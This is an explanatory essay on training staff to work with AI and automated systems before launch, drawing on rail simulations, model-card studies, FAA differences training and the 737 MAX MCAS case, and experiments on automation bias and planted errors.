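Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reported in March 2026 that the NRC had finalised a separate licensing framework for advanced reactors. Some plants using it may not need site-specific operator licences, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The NRC's new draft guidance on simulators endorses the 2018 edition of ANS 3.5. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* gives 15 May 2026 as the deadline for comments.

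### Automatic trains in a Dutch simulator

A Dutch rail study used a simulation to let people try an unfinished system that they would have to work with. The system drives a train between stations while the driver monitors it and closes the doors. It optimises the train's trajectory and is not a language model. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation as the first in the Netherlands to connect such trains with traffic control and involve working controllers.

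The researchers linked a mock traffic control centre in Utrecht by telephone to a driving simulator in another room. Seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and 6 network controllers took part over seven days. Traffic controllers set routes and deal with incidents, and network controllers reroute or cancel trains. In the morning each team worked through two scenarios with today's trains. In the first, several trains ran 6 to 10 minutes late. In the second, there was a police intervention at Schiphol Airport station and a broken switch elsewhere. In the afternoon, after a short training session, the teams repeated both scenarios with every train automated.

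Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each session. The table gives the averages.

| Role | Delays, today's trains | Delays, automatic trains | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, automatic trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train driver | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controller | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controller | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The controllers' workload rose significantly in the delay scenario, but the difference in the disruption scenario was not statistically significant. Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day, a small but statistically significant drop.

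The debriefings explained much of the extra work. Dutch traffic controllers now handle a delay locally by changing when the system sets a route, without changing the timetable. Automatic trains follow the planned times, so a network controller has to replan the train's path instead. The software didn't help either group of controllers find or resolve conflicts, and controllers judged this version unacceptable for operational use. Some drivers wanted to see when the system was about to brake, since they might be held responsible for its errors. The mismatch in roles was the most useful result, and the project team learned of it while both the software and the procedures could still change.

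The ratings are less reliable. All the teams worked with the automatic trains last, in scenarios they already knew, and said this familiarity made the work easier. That should have lowered the afternoon ratings, so repetition probably did not cause the rise, although unfamiliar workstations and software bugs may have contributed. Only three drivers, nine traffic controllers and four network controllers rated the automated delay session. Technical faults interrupted so many runs that the researchers did not analyse performance.

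On nine questions about how well the simulation matched real work, traffic controllers gave it 3.9 out of 5 and drivers gave it 3.1. Some drivers said that missing trackside signs made their job harder, whereas earlier research suggests that drivers of automatic trains have too little to do. Training on this simulator would therefore prepare drivers for the wrong problem. The fall in trust is hard to interpret, because participants may have been reacting to faults that the finished system won't have. The simulator also couldn't stage accidents or other emergencies, the situations in which operators would most need practice.

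### Simulating the ward without the staff

Some simulators contain no operators. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lam, 2026) reviewed studies that tested medical software in a computer model of the care around it. A search in May 2023 found 886 studies that proposed or evaluated such software, but only 21 met the review's criteria by simulating the clinical workflow. Seventeen of those dated from 2019 or later.

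A common technique is *discrete-event simulation*, which moves from one event to the next. For a ward alert, the program might create patients, give each a risk score, send an alert when the score passes a threshold, and occupy a nurse for ten minutes. One nurse can just keep up with six evenly spaced alerts an hour. If four arrive together, the last patient waits half an hour. Before training any nurses, a hospital can run the program thousands of times with different thresholds to estimate how many it needs.

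Computer modelling complements practice with people but cannot replace it. Nineteen of the 21 studies measured outcomes for patients, and none measured outcomes for staff, such as burnout. Five included assumptions about staff, such as the probability that a clinician sees an alert and acts on it. Modellers have to choose that probability before anyone has used the alert, and if clinicians follow half as many alerts as the model assumes, much of the predicted benefit may disappear. A hospital could get a better estimate from a Wizard of Oz test or a scripted session and use it in the model.

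### Why a language model is harder to simulate

Vogtle's simulators could stand in for a reactor that had never run because engineers can calculate how a new core will behave from the same physics that applies to old ones. The NRC notes that such models are good enough to reveal faults in the plant's own design, such as components of the wrong size. Human error was much less predictable, and the unfinished part of the AP1000 simulators was the part designed around people. With a language model, the machine's behaviour is unpredictable too.

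Developers have no comparable equations for predicting what a language model will answer. The reliable way to find out is to run it, so a team that has the finished model can put a copy in the simulated workplace. A team training people for next year's version cannot do this. Further training of the model may fix the errors that staff have learned to expect and introduce others, and no design document lists these changes in advance.

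The range of possible inputs is also much wider. A reactor operator has a fixed set of controls, whereas a nurse can ask an assistant anything, in any words, and small differences in wording can change the answer. Answers to the same question often vary by chance too, so even if the team runs one question 100 times and gets no wrong answers, the true error rate could still be around 3%. A system that keeps learning after release is even harder to simulate, because its behaviour will depend on how staff use it, which the simulator would also have to predict.

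Until the system is finished, trainers can run each training case many times on the closest available model, save the answers and have the simulator pick one at random, so that trainees see realistic variation. When the new version arrives, they can run the same cases again. If the answers to a case have changed, the lessons based on it probably need to change too.

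## Teaching from documentation

Operators can read about a system before it is installed, as long as the writer knows how it will behave. Correcting a page takes an afternoon. A nurse who reads two pages about a future alert can learn what it predicts, which data it uses and whom to call, though reading won't make her any quicker at answering it.

*Instructions for use* are a supplier's directions to the people who will operate its product, and the law requires them for some systems. A *model card* is a short, standard description of a trained model, with its intended uses, test results and known limitations. A *system card* covers a whole product, including the risks of deploying it. *Differences training* is short and covers only what has changed from a system the operator already knows; in its simplest form it is a handout.

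### What a nurse needs that a developer does not

Researchers introduced model cards in 2019 so that people could evaluate a model and adopt it responsibly, according to *Knowledge Cards* (2026). That suits a programmer choosing between models or a hospital deciding whether to buy one, but a nurse using the system needs to know what it decides, what it leaves to her, when it fails, what a failure looks like on her screen, and what to do then.

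Operators need to know what to do about a model's weaknesses and whether they will be able to see it fail. Both matter much less to a developer. If a model is weak on patients with missing blood results, a developer can collect more data or retrain it. A nurse using the model can do neither, so knowing about the weakness helps her only if she is also told what to do about it. She may also be unable to see the failure. When a ward alert misses a deteriorating patient, her screen looks exactly as it does for a patient who is well.

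*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes a "human-AI card" listing the minimum people should know before working with a model. The card covers the model's inputs and outputs, its training data, how accurate people and the AI each are at the task, and the groups of cases where the AI's accuracy differs from its average. The comparison with people is useful because an operator who knows only that a model is 85% accurate can't tell whether to defer to it. In the study, the card came before practice on worked cases.

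Many published cards would give a trainer little to work with. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, had a card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. Popular models may have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 popular cards, and a keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. A keyword search can't show whether that material would be useful on a ward.

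*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that developers mostly document the model's details, training data and intended use, and are weaker on limitations and evaluation. It also cites a significant gap between the performance providers claim and the performance independent users get. A hospital that copies an accuracy figure from a model card into a handout may therefore teach its nurses a number that is wrong for its own wards.

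*Knowledge Cards* raises a further difficulty. Developers state limitations in prose for the system as a whole, but an operator is always dealing with a particular case. The paper proposes a machine-readable record of the concepts a system reasons with. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) instead looks at turning the text of such documents into requirements for software engineers. Trainers on a hospital ward similarly have to turn a description of the model into directions for a nurse.

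There is much less evidence about how readers use documentation than about what developers write in it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a study that compared interactive model cards with standard ones, using 20 non-expert analysts. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), the interactive cards supported users' understanding better. But operators often lack the time to look things up that an analyst examining a model at a desk has.

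### Reading compared with practice

The most direct test comes from *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025). In their computer game, a participant flew one aircraft and an AI agent flew another. Together they had four minutes to classify targets on a map as neutral or hostile and to identify the hostile targets' weapons. Classifying a target was safe, but identifying a weapon meant flying within its range and risking damage. The researchers had made the agent's aircraft tougher than the participant's, so the participant had a good reason to send the agent to identify weapons.

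Participants could let the agent choose its own priorities (Auto mode), set its priorities themselves, or steer it directly.

Sixty people took part, in three groups of 20. Everyone had a general briefing and flew a practice round, but only the second group practised with the agent. The first group read a six-page model card on how the agent planned its path and chose targets, where it was stronger or weaker than a person, and how it worked technically. The third, a control group, learned only that the agent would help and how to command it. Each participant then flew four scored rounds and finally answered three quiz questions about what the agent would do in a given situation.

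| | Read the card | Practised with the agent | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score per round | 1287 | 1295 | 1275 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz score out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct on whether it prefers a distant cluster to one near target | 60.0% | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| Correct on whether it makes detours to nearby targets | 80.0% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| Correct on whether it favours a quadrant with six more targets | 45.0% | 47.4% | 30.0% |

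The average scores were nearly identical, and the quiz results did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). The readers' scores look more consistent, but the difference in spread was not significant either. With 20 people in each group and scores that varied this much, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 100 points, so it doesn't prove that preparation made no difference.

The correct answer to the quadrant question was no, because in Auto mode the agent favoured a quarter of the map only if it held at least seven more unknown targets than the next-fullest quarter. The readers had studied the agent's decision rules, but fewer than half of them got this yes-or-no question right, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing. Most participants later said that the formulas behind the agent's priorities were too complex to use during the game.

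Reading did change how people played. Both the readers and those who had practised sent the agent after weapons significantly more often than the control group did. The difference was clearest in the first two rounds, before the control group began to work out the same strategy for itself, so preparation saved people some trial and error.

The readers took the strategy furthest. Many gave the agent all the dangerous work and kept their own aircraft out of range. That typically earned about 1300 points, 600 for finding all the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To score higher, participants had to finish early, which meant taking some of the risk themselves because the agent could not identify every weapon in time alone. The best players managed this, but many who tried lost more points through damage than they gained. Bowers and colleagues regard the readers as too fixed on the safe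 strategy, but that judgement depends on the scoring. The readers had the highest average in the final round, and a commander with a crew on board might well prefer their results.

Readers also steered the agent directly more often than the other groups and used Auto mode less, and both differences were statistically significant. Six people who had not practised with the agent, some of them readers, avoided Auto mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment when points were at stake. Those who had practised had been able to try it before points counted, although they reported significantly more effort and frustration afterwards. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read, and on a ward those rounds would involve real patients.

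In interviews, 23 participants said it was useful to know how the agent chose its path and targets, and 13 said the same of its strengths and weaknesses. These answers support telling operators what the system decides and where it fails. Participants who already knew about AI wanted more technical detail. But among participants who had read the documentation or practised, those who already knew about AI scored lower on the quiz than those who didn't (1.45 against 2.11), possibly because they expected the agent to behave like systems they knew. The researchers call this a weak trend. If the trend is real, a hospital should have doctors who already know about AI read the documentation too.

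The 60 participants came from one university and were between 18 and 39 years old. All of them had played video games, and 55 reported playing more than five hours a week. They also used the information within the same session, whereas staff preparing for a launch may have to remember it for weeks.

The agent followed fixed rules, so its designers could write down exactly what it would do. Documentation for a machine-learning model can only describe tendencies found in testing, so reading it may help less than it did here. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free experimentation. The three groups' different strengths make this a reasonable conclusion, but no group in the experiment tried the full combination.

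### When a handout is enough

Aviation regulators have a method for deciding when pilots can learn about a change by reading. A board at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares two versions of an aircraft item by item, starting from a list the manufacturer proposes. It then gives each difference a training level from A to E. The levels below follow the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) on the Boeing 737.

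| Level | Typical method | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A | Handout or bulletin | Pilots already understand the system, procedures hardly change, and safety does not suffer if they forget the information or never read it |
| B | Video, computer lesson or class | The systems work in similar ways, but pilots have to understand the change |
| C | Interactive computer course or a trainer for one system | Pilots need to practise a particular system or task |
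| D | Flight training device or basic full flight simulator | Pilots need to combine several skills in real time |
| E | Advanced full flight simulator or the aircraft | The whole task differs significantly, often because the aircraft handles differently |

The highest-rated difference sets the minimum training level for the whole change, so twenty trivial differences and one at Level D still require Level D training. Software differences can fall anywhere on the scale. Pilots who know one version of the 737's flight management software can qualify on the next with a handout, but some older 737s have a replacement flight management system that requires Level C.

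The FAA's condition about forgetting is a good test for any memo to staff. A memo is enough only if nothing bad happens when nobody reads it. It would be enough to announce a new colour for the alert icon, but staff would need more than a memo if nurses' notes were removed from CHARTwatch's inputs.

This method needs a list of differences, and compiling one for a new version of an AI model may require rerunning the training cases. Someone also has to keep the list current. The FAA, for example, later reopened its 737 report to add training for a touchscreen control unit.

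### What Boeing left out about MCAS

Differences training for the Boeing 737 MAX omitted the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pilots needed to know about. MCAS was conventional flight-control software, not AI. The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older aircraft, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor for *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

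Boeing wanted 737NG pilots to be able to move to its successor, the 737 MAX, with no more than Level B training, which involves no simulator. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2011 contract under which Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and held options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

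In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to their minutes, emphasising a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

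The FAA provisionally approved Level B training that August. It estimated that pilots could complete the computer-based course in about two hours, although Boeing had expected 16.

This plan depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope with an MCAS malfunction, even though most did not know that MCAS existed. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a pilot to respond to such a condition, but in November 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, though the rules did not require it to.

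In August 2018, Boeing also gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that explained an alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Boeing had known for a year that this alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, including Lion Air's.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

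The committee's account comes from its Democratic staff, who had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to work from. They blame faulty design and weak oversight as well as poor training. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which a fuller manual would not have changed, and nobody can know whether a fuller manual would have saved either flight.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Using the switches therefore worked, if pilots recognised in time that they needed to. The crews of the two flights that crashed had to recognise this amid numerous alarms, which US accident investigators thought had probably confused them, according to Good Morning America. The captain of the flight that landed safely had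 not mentioned the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew could not learn from his experience either.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing proposed training pilots on MCAS with printed material, known as Level A training. Under the FAA's criteria, that level is for information that pilots can safely forget. Claims Journal's *FAA Board Sees No Need for New Boeing 737 Max Simulator Training* (2019) reported that in April 2019, after the second crash, an FAA board drafted a requirement for ground training on MCAS but no new simulator sessions. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reported that in January 2020 Boeing agreed to support simulator training.

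The FAA's final requirements, in November 2020, called for much more than two hours at a computer. Before flying the MAX, every pilot has to study MCAS and the revised emergency checklists on the ground, and then train in a full flight simulator. Each pilot must be at the controls when MCAS activates, and must deal with a runaway stabiliser by trimming the aircraft manually. Crews also practise taking off with a false angle-of-attack reading and setting priorities when one fault sets off several alerts. The FAA added some of this training for pilots of the older 737NG too, because its warning and trim systems are similar.

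An AI supplier can be under similar commercial pressure. An update is harder to sell if a hospital has to take nurses off the ward for training, so the supplier has a reason to call a new model a minor revision. A hospital should therefore use its own tests of the system to decide how much training an update needs, rather than rely on the supplier's label.

### Turning a limitation into an instruction

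An operator's document should connect a *trigger*, something the operator can notice, with an action. The agent's quadrant rule in the experiment by Bowers and colleagues had neither a trigger nor an action, because a player under fire can't count the targets in four quarters of a map. It could have read, "If you want the agent to search the busiest quarter, select that quarter yourself." This is correct whether the difference is six targets or seven, so the player doesn't have to remember a number.

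A vaguer limitation takes more work. Suppose the card for a ward alert contains the sentence "Performance may be reduced in patients with incomplete data." This is true but useless to a nurse, since almost every patient's data are incomplete in some way. Before rewriting the sentence, the trainer needs the developers to answer four questions. The answers here are invented.

| Question for the developers | Their answer |
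|---|---|
| Which missing data matter? | Blood results more than 24 hours old, or none at all |
| What goes wrong? | The alert misses more of the patients who later deteriorate |
| What does the nurse see? | An ordinary low-risk score, with no warning |
| What can she do about it? | Examine the patient and call the doctor without waiting for an alert |

The trainer can then write: "If a patient has had no blood results in the past 24 hours, do not take a low score as reassurance. Take a full set of vital signs and examine the patient. If you are worried, call the doctor, whatever the score."

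The developers may not have the answers. If they have never tested the model on patients without recent blood results, the vague sentence on the card was a guess, and they need to run that test before anybody trains a nurse. Nurses also need to be able to see the trigger while they work. If the time of the last blood test is three screens away from the score, few nurses will check it on a busy night. It would be better to change the software to display "not enough data" instead of a low score, so nurses have one less instruction to remember.

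Before printing the instruction, the trainer can give it to a nurse who hasn't seen it, along with a few invented patient records, and ask what she would do for each patient. If she accepts the low score of a patient with no blood results, the instruction may be badly worded, or she may have understood it but need practice applying it.

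## Practising with the AI, including its errors

A nurse who has read that a low score means little without recent blood results may still forget this on a busy night. To make it a habit, she has to apply it to one patient after another and find out each time whether she was right. AI researchers call this kind of practice *onboarding*.

In one round of practice, the nurse reads a patient's record, decides what she would do and predicts whether the alert will appear. Then she sees whether it does and makes a final decision. Finally, the trainer tells her what happened to the patient, whether the alert was right and what kind of case it was.

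Her first decision lets the trainer see whether the alert changed her mind and, if so, whether for the better. Her prediction tests her mental model of the software, because she can judge a patient correctly and still be wrong about what the software will do. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes good reliance similarly. The doctor forms a view first, treats the AI's output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. Sánchez proposes this as an ideal and doesn't claim to have observed doctors working this way.

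The trainer has to name the kind of case because people often fail to identify it themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* cites an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which participants saw examples and then had to describe where an AI was strong or weak. Only half did so accurately, and they later performed significantly better than the rest.

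### Finding the AI's weak regions

The 2023 study therefore used an algorithm to find the patterns and put them into words. For each case, the algorithm needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gave alone, and a record of whether a person working with the AI relied on it. Software converts each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. The algorithm then looks for a *region*, a cluster of cases in which people would do better by following a rule such as "use the AI's answer" or "ignore the AI's answer".

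It scores each possible region by its gain:

gain = sum over the region's cases of (cost of the person's usual decision − cost of following the rule)

If every mistake counts as 1, the gain is the number of mistakes that the rule would prevent. For example, if people get 30 of 100 night-time images wrong by following their usual habits, and would get 18 wrong by always accepting the AI's answer, the gain is 12. The algorithm also limits a region's size and requires the same rule to suit most of its cases, so that the lesson is neither trivial nor misleading. It adds one region at a time, and each new search counts only the mistakes that the earlier rules would leave.

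A language model then describes the region from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The algorithm looks for an outside case that resembles the description and an inside case that doesn't, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In one example, the first description of a region mentioned highways at night but not that they were empty. A busy city street at night showed what was missing, and the final description specified uncongested highways.

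In each lesson, participants worked on one case with the AI's answer already visible, then learned whether they and the AI were right. Next, they read the description of the region, the rule to follow, and how accurate people and the AI were there. They could also browse other examples. At the end, they repeated every lesson they had got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. All groups saw general information about the AI, so the comparison measures only the effect of the lessons.

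| Average accuracy | Road images | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, no lessons, but a recommendation beside each answer | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the road images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a significant gain (p = 0.042). People accepted the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases after the lessons, compared with 16.5% without them, so onboarding can correct too little reliance as well as too much. Another group practised with feedback but received no descriptions of regions, and its accuracy of 80.4% was not significantly better than that of people who had no lessons. That group's cases also came from a different algorithm, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

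The lessons made no difference on MMLU. The researchers suggest that people already had good reason to rely on the AI, which was about 20 points more accurate than they were, and that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes admitted that it could not answer. Showing a recommendation beside each answer seems to have made matters worse, but this effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

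### Why the MMLU lessons failed

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They first asked whether a language model's errors form patterns worth teaching, using two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall within a pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Suppose a ward alert makes 50 errors in total, and that among 30 patients without recent blood results it is wrong about 10 and right about 20. The pattern has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5, which means the alert is wrong about one such patient in three.

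At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-3.5 had five weak topics on a set of school mathematics problems. Together, these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. (The analysis left out one topic with 0% accuracy.) Somebody who learned GPT-4o's one weak topic perfectly would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of the errors counted. If better models generally fail less often and less predictably, trainers will have fewer weak topics to teach and will have to spend more of the training time on how to check an answer.

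Another possible cause was the quality of the descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well generated descriptions matched the known patterns, the 2023 algorithm averaged 3.25 at best. Giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common sometimes scored close to 4. The MMLU participants may therefore have studied inaccurate lessons.

Finally, the researchers questioned whether team accuracy was the right measure, because somebody may know that the AI is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question. Stringham and colleagues gave 20 people the original MMLU lessons and asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant. But everyone answered the same questions before and after the lessons, and there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from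 seeing the questions twice. The participants were also mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

Some lessons made people worse at predicting the AI's failures. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A trainer should therefore include cases that resemble those in a weak region but fall outside it. A nurse who has learned to distrust low scores when blood results are missing also needs to see patients whose results are recent and whose low scores are correct. She needs to know whom to ask, too, when she distrusts the score but can't judge the patient herself.

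### Choosing which errors to show

Experiments on older automation give clearer evidence about planting errors in training. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. A conventional software aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening readings from tanks, valves and sensors.

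The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid then correctly detected and diagnosed all ten faults for half the students. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure those students knew about both. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It correctly detected and diagnosed nine faults and missed the tenth.

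Of the students who had only been warned, 80% also missed the fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, because the warned students had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. On a ward, a patient might die as a result of that first failure.

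At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. The students who had that practice had learned to watch for faults when no alarm sounded, but not to check the aid's diagnosis when one did. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system any more closely when no alarm had sounded.

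Only 23 students completed the 2008 experiment, but together the two experiments give good reason to practise handling each kind of failure separately. Nurses need practice with cases the alert misses and with false alarms. Staff who use an assistant that summarises records need practice with summaries that leave out an allergy and with summaries that invent one. They can catch an invention by checking each statement in the summary against the record, but to notice an omission they have to read the record for anything the summary left out.

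In a larger experiment, *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) put 88 engineering students through a similar simulation. All the students had again received a warning, but the aid gave only half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of those who had seen it fail followed the advice, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

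One early failure therefore had a marked effect, which supports planting an error near the start of practice, before trainees get used to trusting the system. However, the failure also made trust fall sharply. Trust recovered slowly and never caught up with the other group's while the aid was working correctly, so the trainer should follow the planted errors with plenty of correct output. The experiment took place within one session and cannot show whether the effect would last until a launch weeks later.

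Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A trainer who only records which screens a nurse opened would miss this, so the trainer should also ask her what she saw.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". A fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would be valuable on a ward, but some nurses would still follow wrong advice.

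### Whether expertise or AI literacy is enough

Even the most experienced staff may need this practice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group classified correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
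|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that evidence of this kind comes from single or limited studies. A reading experiment can't establish how often such errors would reach patients.

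Other studies also found that junior staff are more vulnerable. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions in breast imaging, more training was associated with much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). But only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions instead of images. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians assessed children's records, sometimes with software that suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training made no correct decisions and fully trained ones were right 66.67% of the time. The published percentages correspond to only ten decisions, with none of four correct for the trainees and four of six for the others.

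Teaching people about AI in general does not make them immune to its errors. Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had already received AI-literacy training. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they receive such training. But a hospital can't treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof that a doctor will catch a particular system's errors.

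Doctors can also underuse good advice. In another randomised trial that Sánchez discusses, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%.

A general AI-literacy test may not measure practical skill. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied a US Navy robotics course that included training for people who would use AI but not build it. Two groups of 13 took part. The trainees improved on practical tasks, but their scores on general AI-literacy tests did not reflect this or broadly predict how well they would do in the final competition. Questions set in a work situation were a better measure. One was about what would happen to a model that predicts landing-gear failures if engineers' reports contained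 only phrases like "mechanical issue". The answer was that the model might struggle to learn from such inconsistent labels.

The groups were small, and the scenario questions were part of the same competition as the tasks they correlated with. Still, Bogart and colleagues sensibly recommend that trainers test practical decisions instead of abstract knowledge. For a ward, that means asking a nurse what she would do about a particular low score, and giving new and experienced nurses the same planted errors.

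### Keeping the skill to work without it

Operators need to be able to do the job without the AI, both to catch its mistakes and to keep working when it is switched off. Bainbridge warned that such skills fade without use, and one medical study suggests that this can happen with AI. After endoscopists began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Sánchez treats this only as a warning sign because something else may have changed between the two periods the study compared.

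The more the automation does, the harder it may be to take over from it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids tested. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that junior staff who consult the AI before learning to assess a patient may never acquire the skill that senior colleagues risk losing.

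One precaution is to test people without the AI before they first use it. In the 2010 experiment, students spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand, and had to pass a 45-minute test the next day before they could take part. This may have made them better at spotting wrong diagnoses. Only 20.4% of those without an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 74% in the 2008 experiment, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

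After the launch, a hospital could have nurses assess a few practice cases without the alert every month or two and compare the results with their scores from before the launch. The cases should come from old or invented records, since withholding a useful alert from real patients just to keep nurses in practice would be hard to justify. Nurses also need to rehearse switching to work without the alert. If it fails halfway through a shift, somebody has to notice, tell the others and work out which patients it had been monitoring.

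### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes a closer relationship between people and AI than an ordinary course could create. Wood argues that people in medicine and war should begin by treating autonomous systems they can't fully understand somewhat like working dogs, and see themselves as "handlers" instead of users. The main examples are military, because soldiers may have to make lethal decisions quickly and with little outside help. Wood thinks this change of role would make it clearer that people are responsible for what happens when they use such systems.

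The analogy fits AI in one important way, because a handler can't read a dog's reasoning either and learns from long experience what it does well, what distracts it and when to hold it back. Wood also warns against treating trust as a single quality. A targeting system may find and hit vehicles reliably but take no account of civilians nearby, so an operator who has learned only how often it hits knows too little to use it.

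Perhaps operators should also help train the AI, as many handlers help train their dogs. A few nurses could work with each early version of a ward alert, mark its bad outputs and watch the developers correct them. They would learn the alert's weaknesses much earlier than their colleagues, and the developers would learn which errors matter on a ward.

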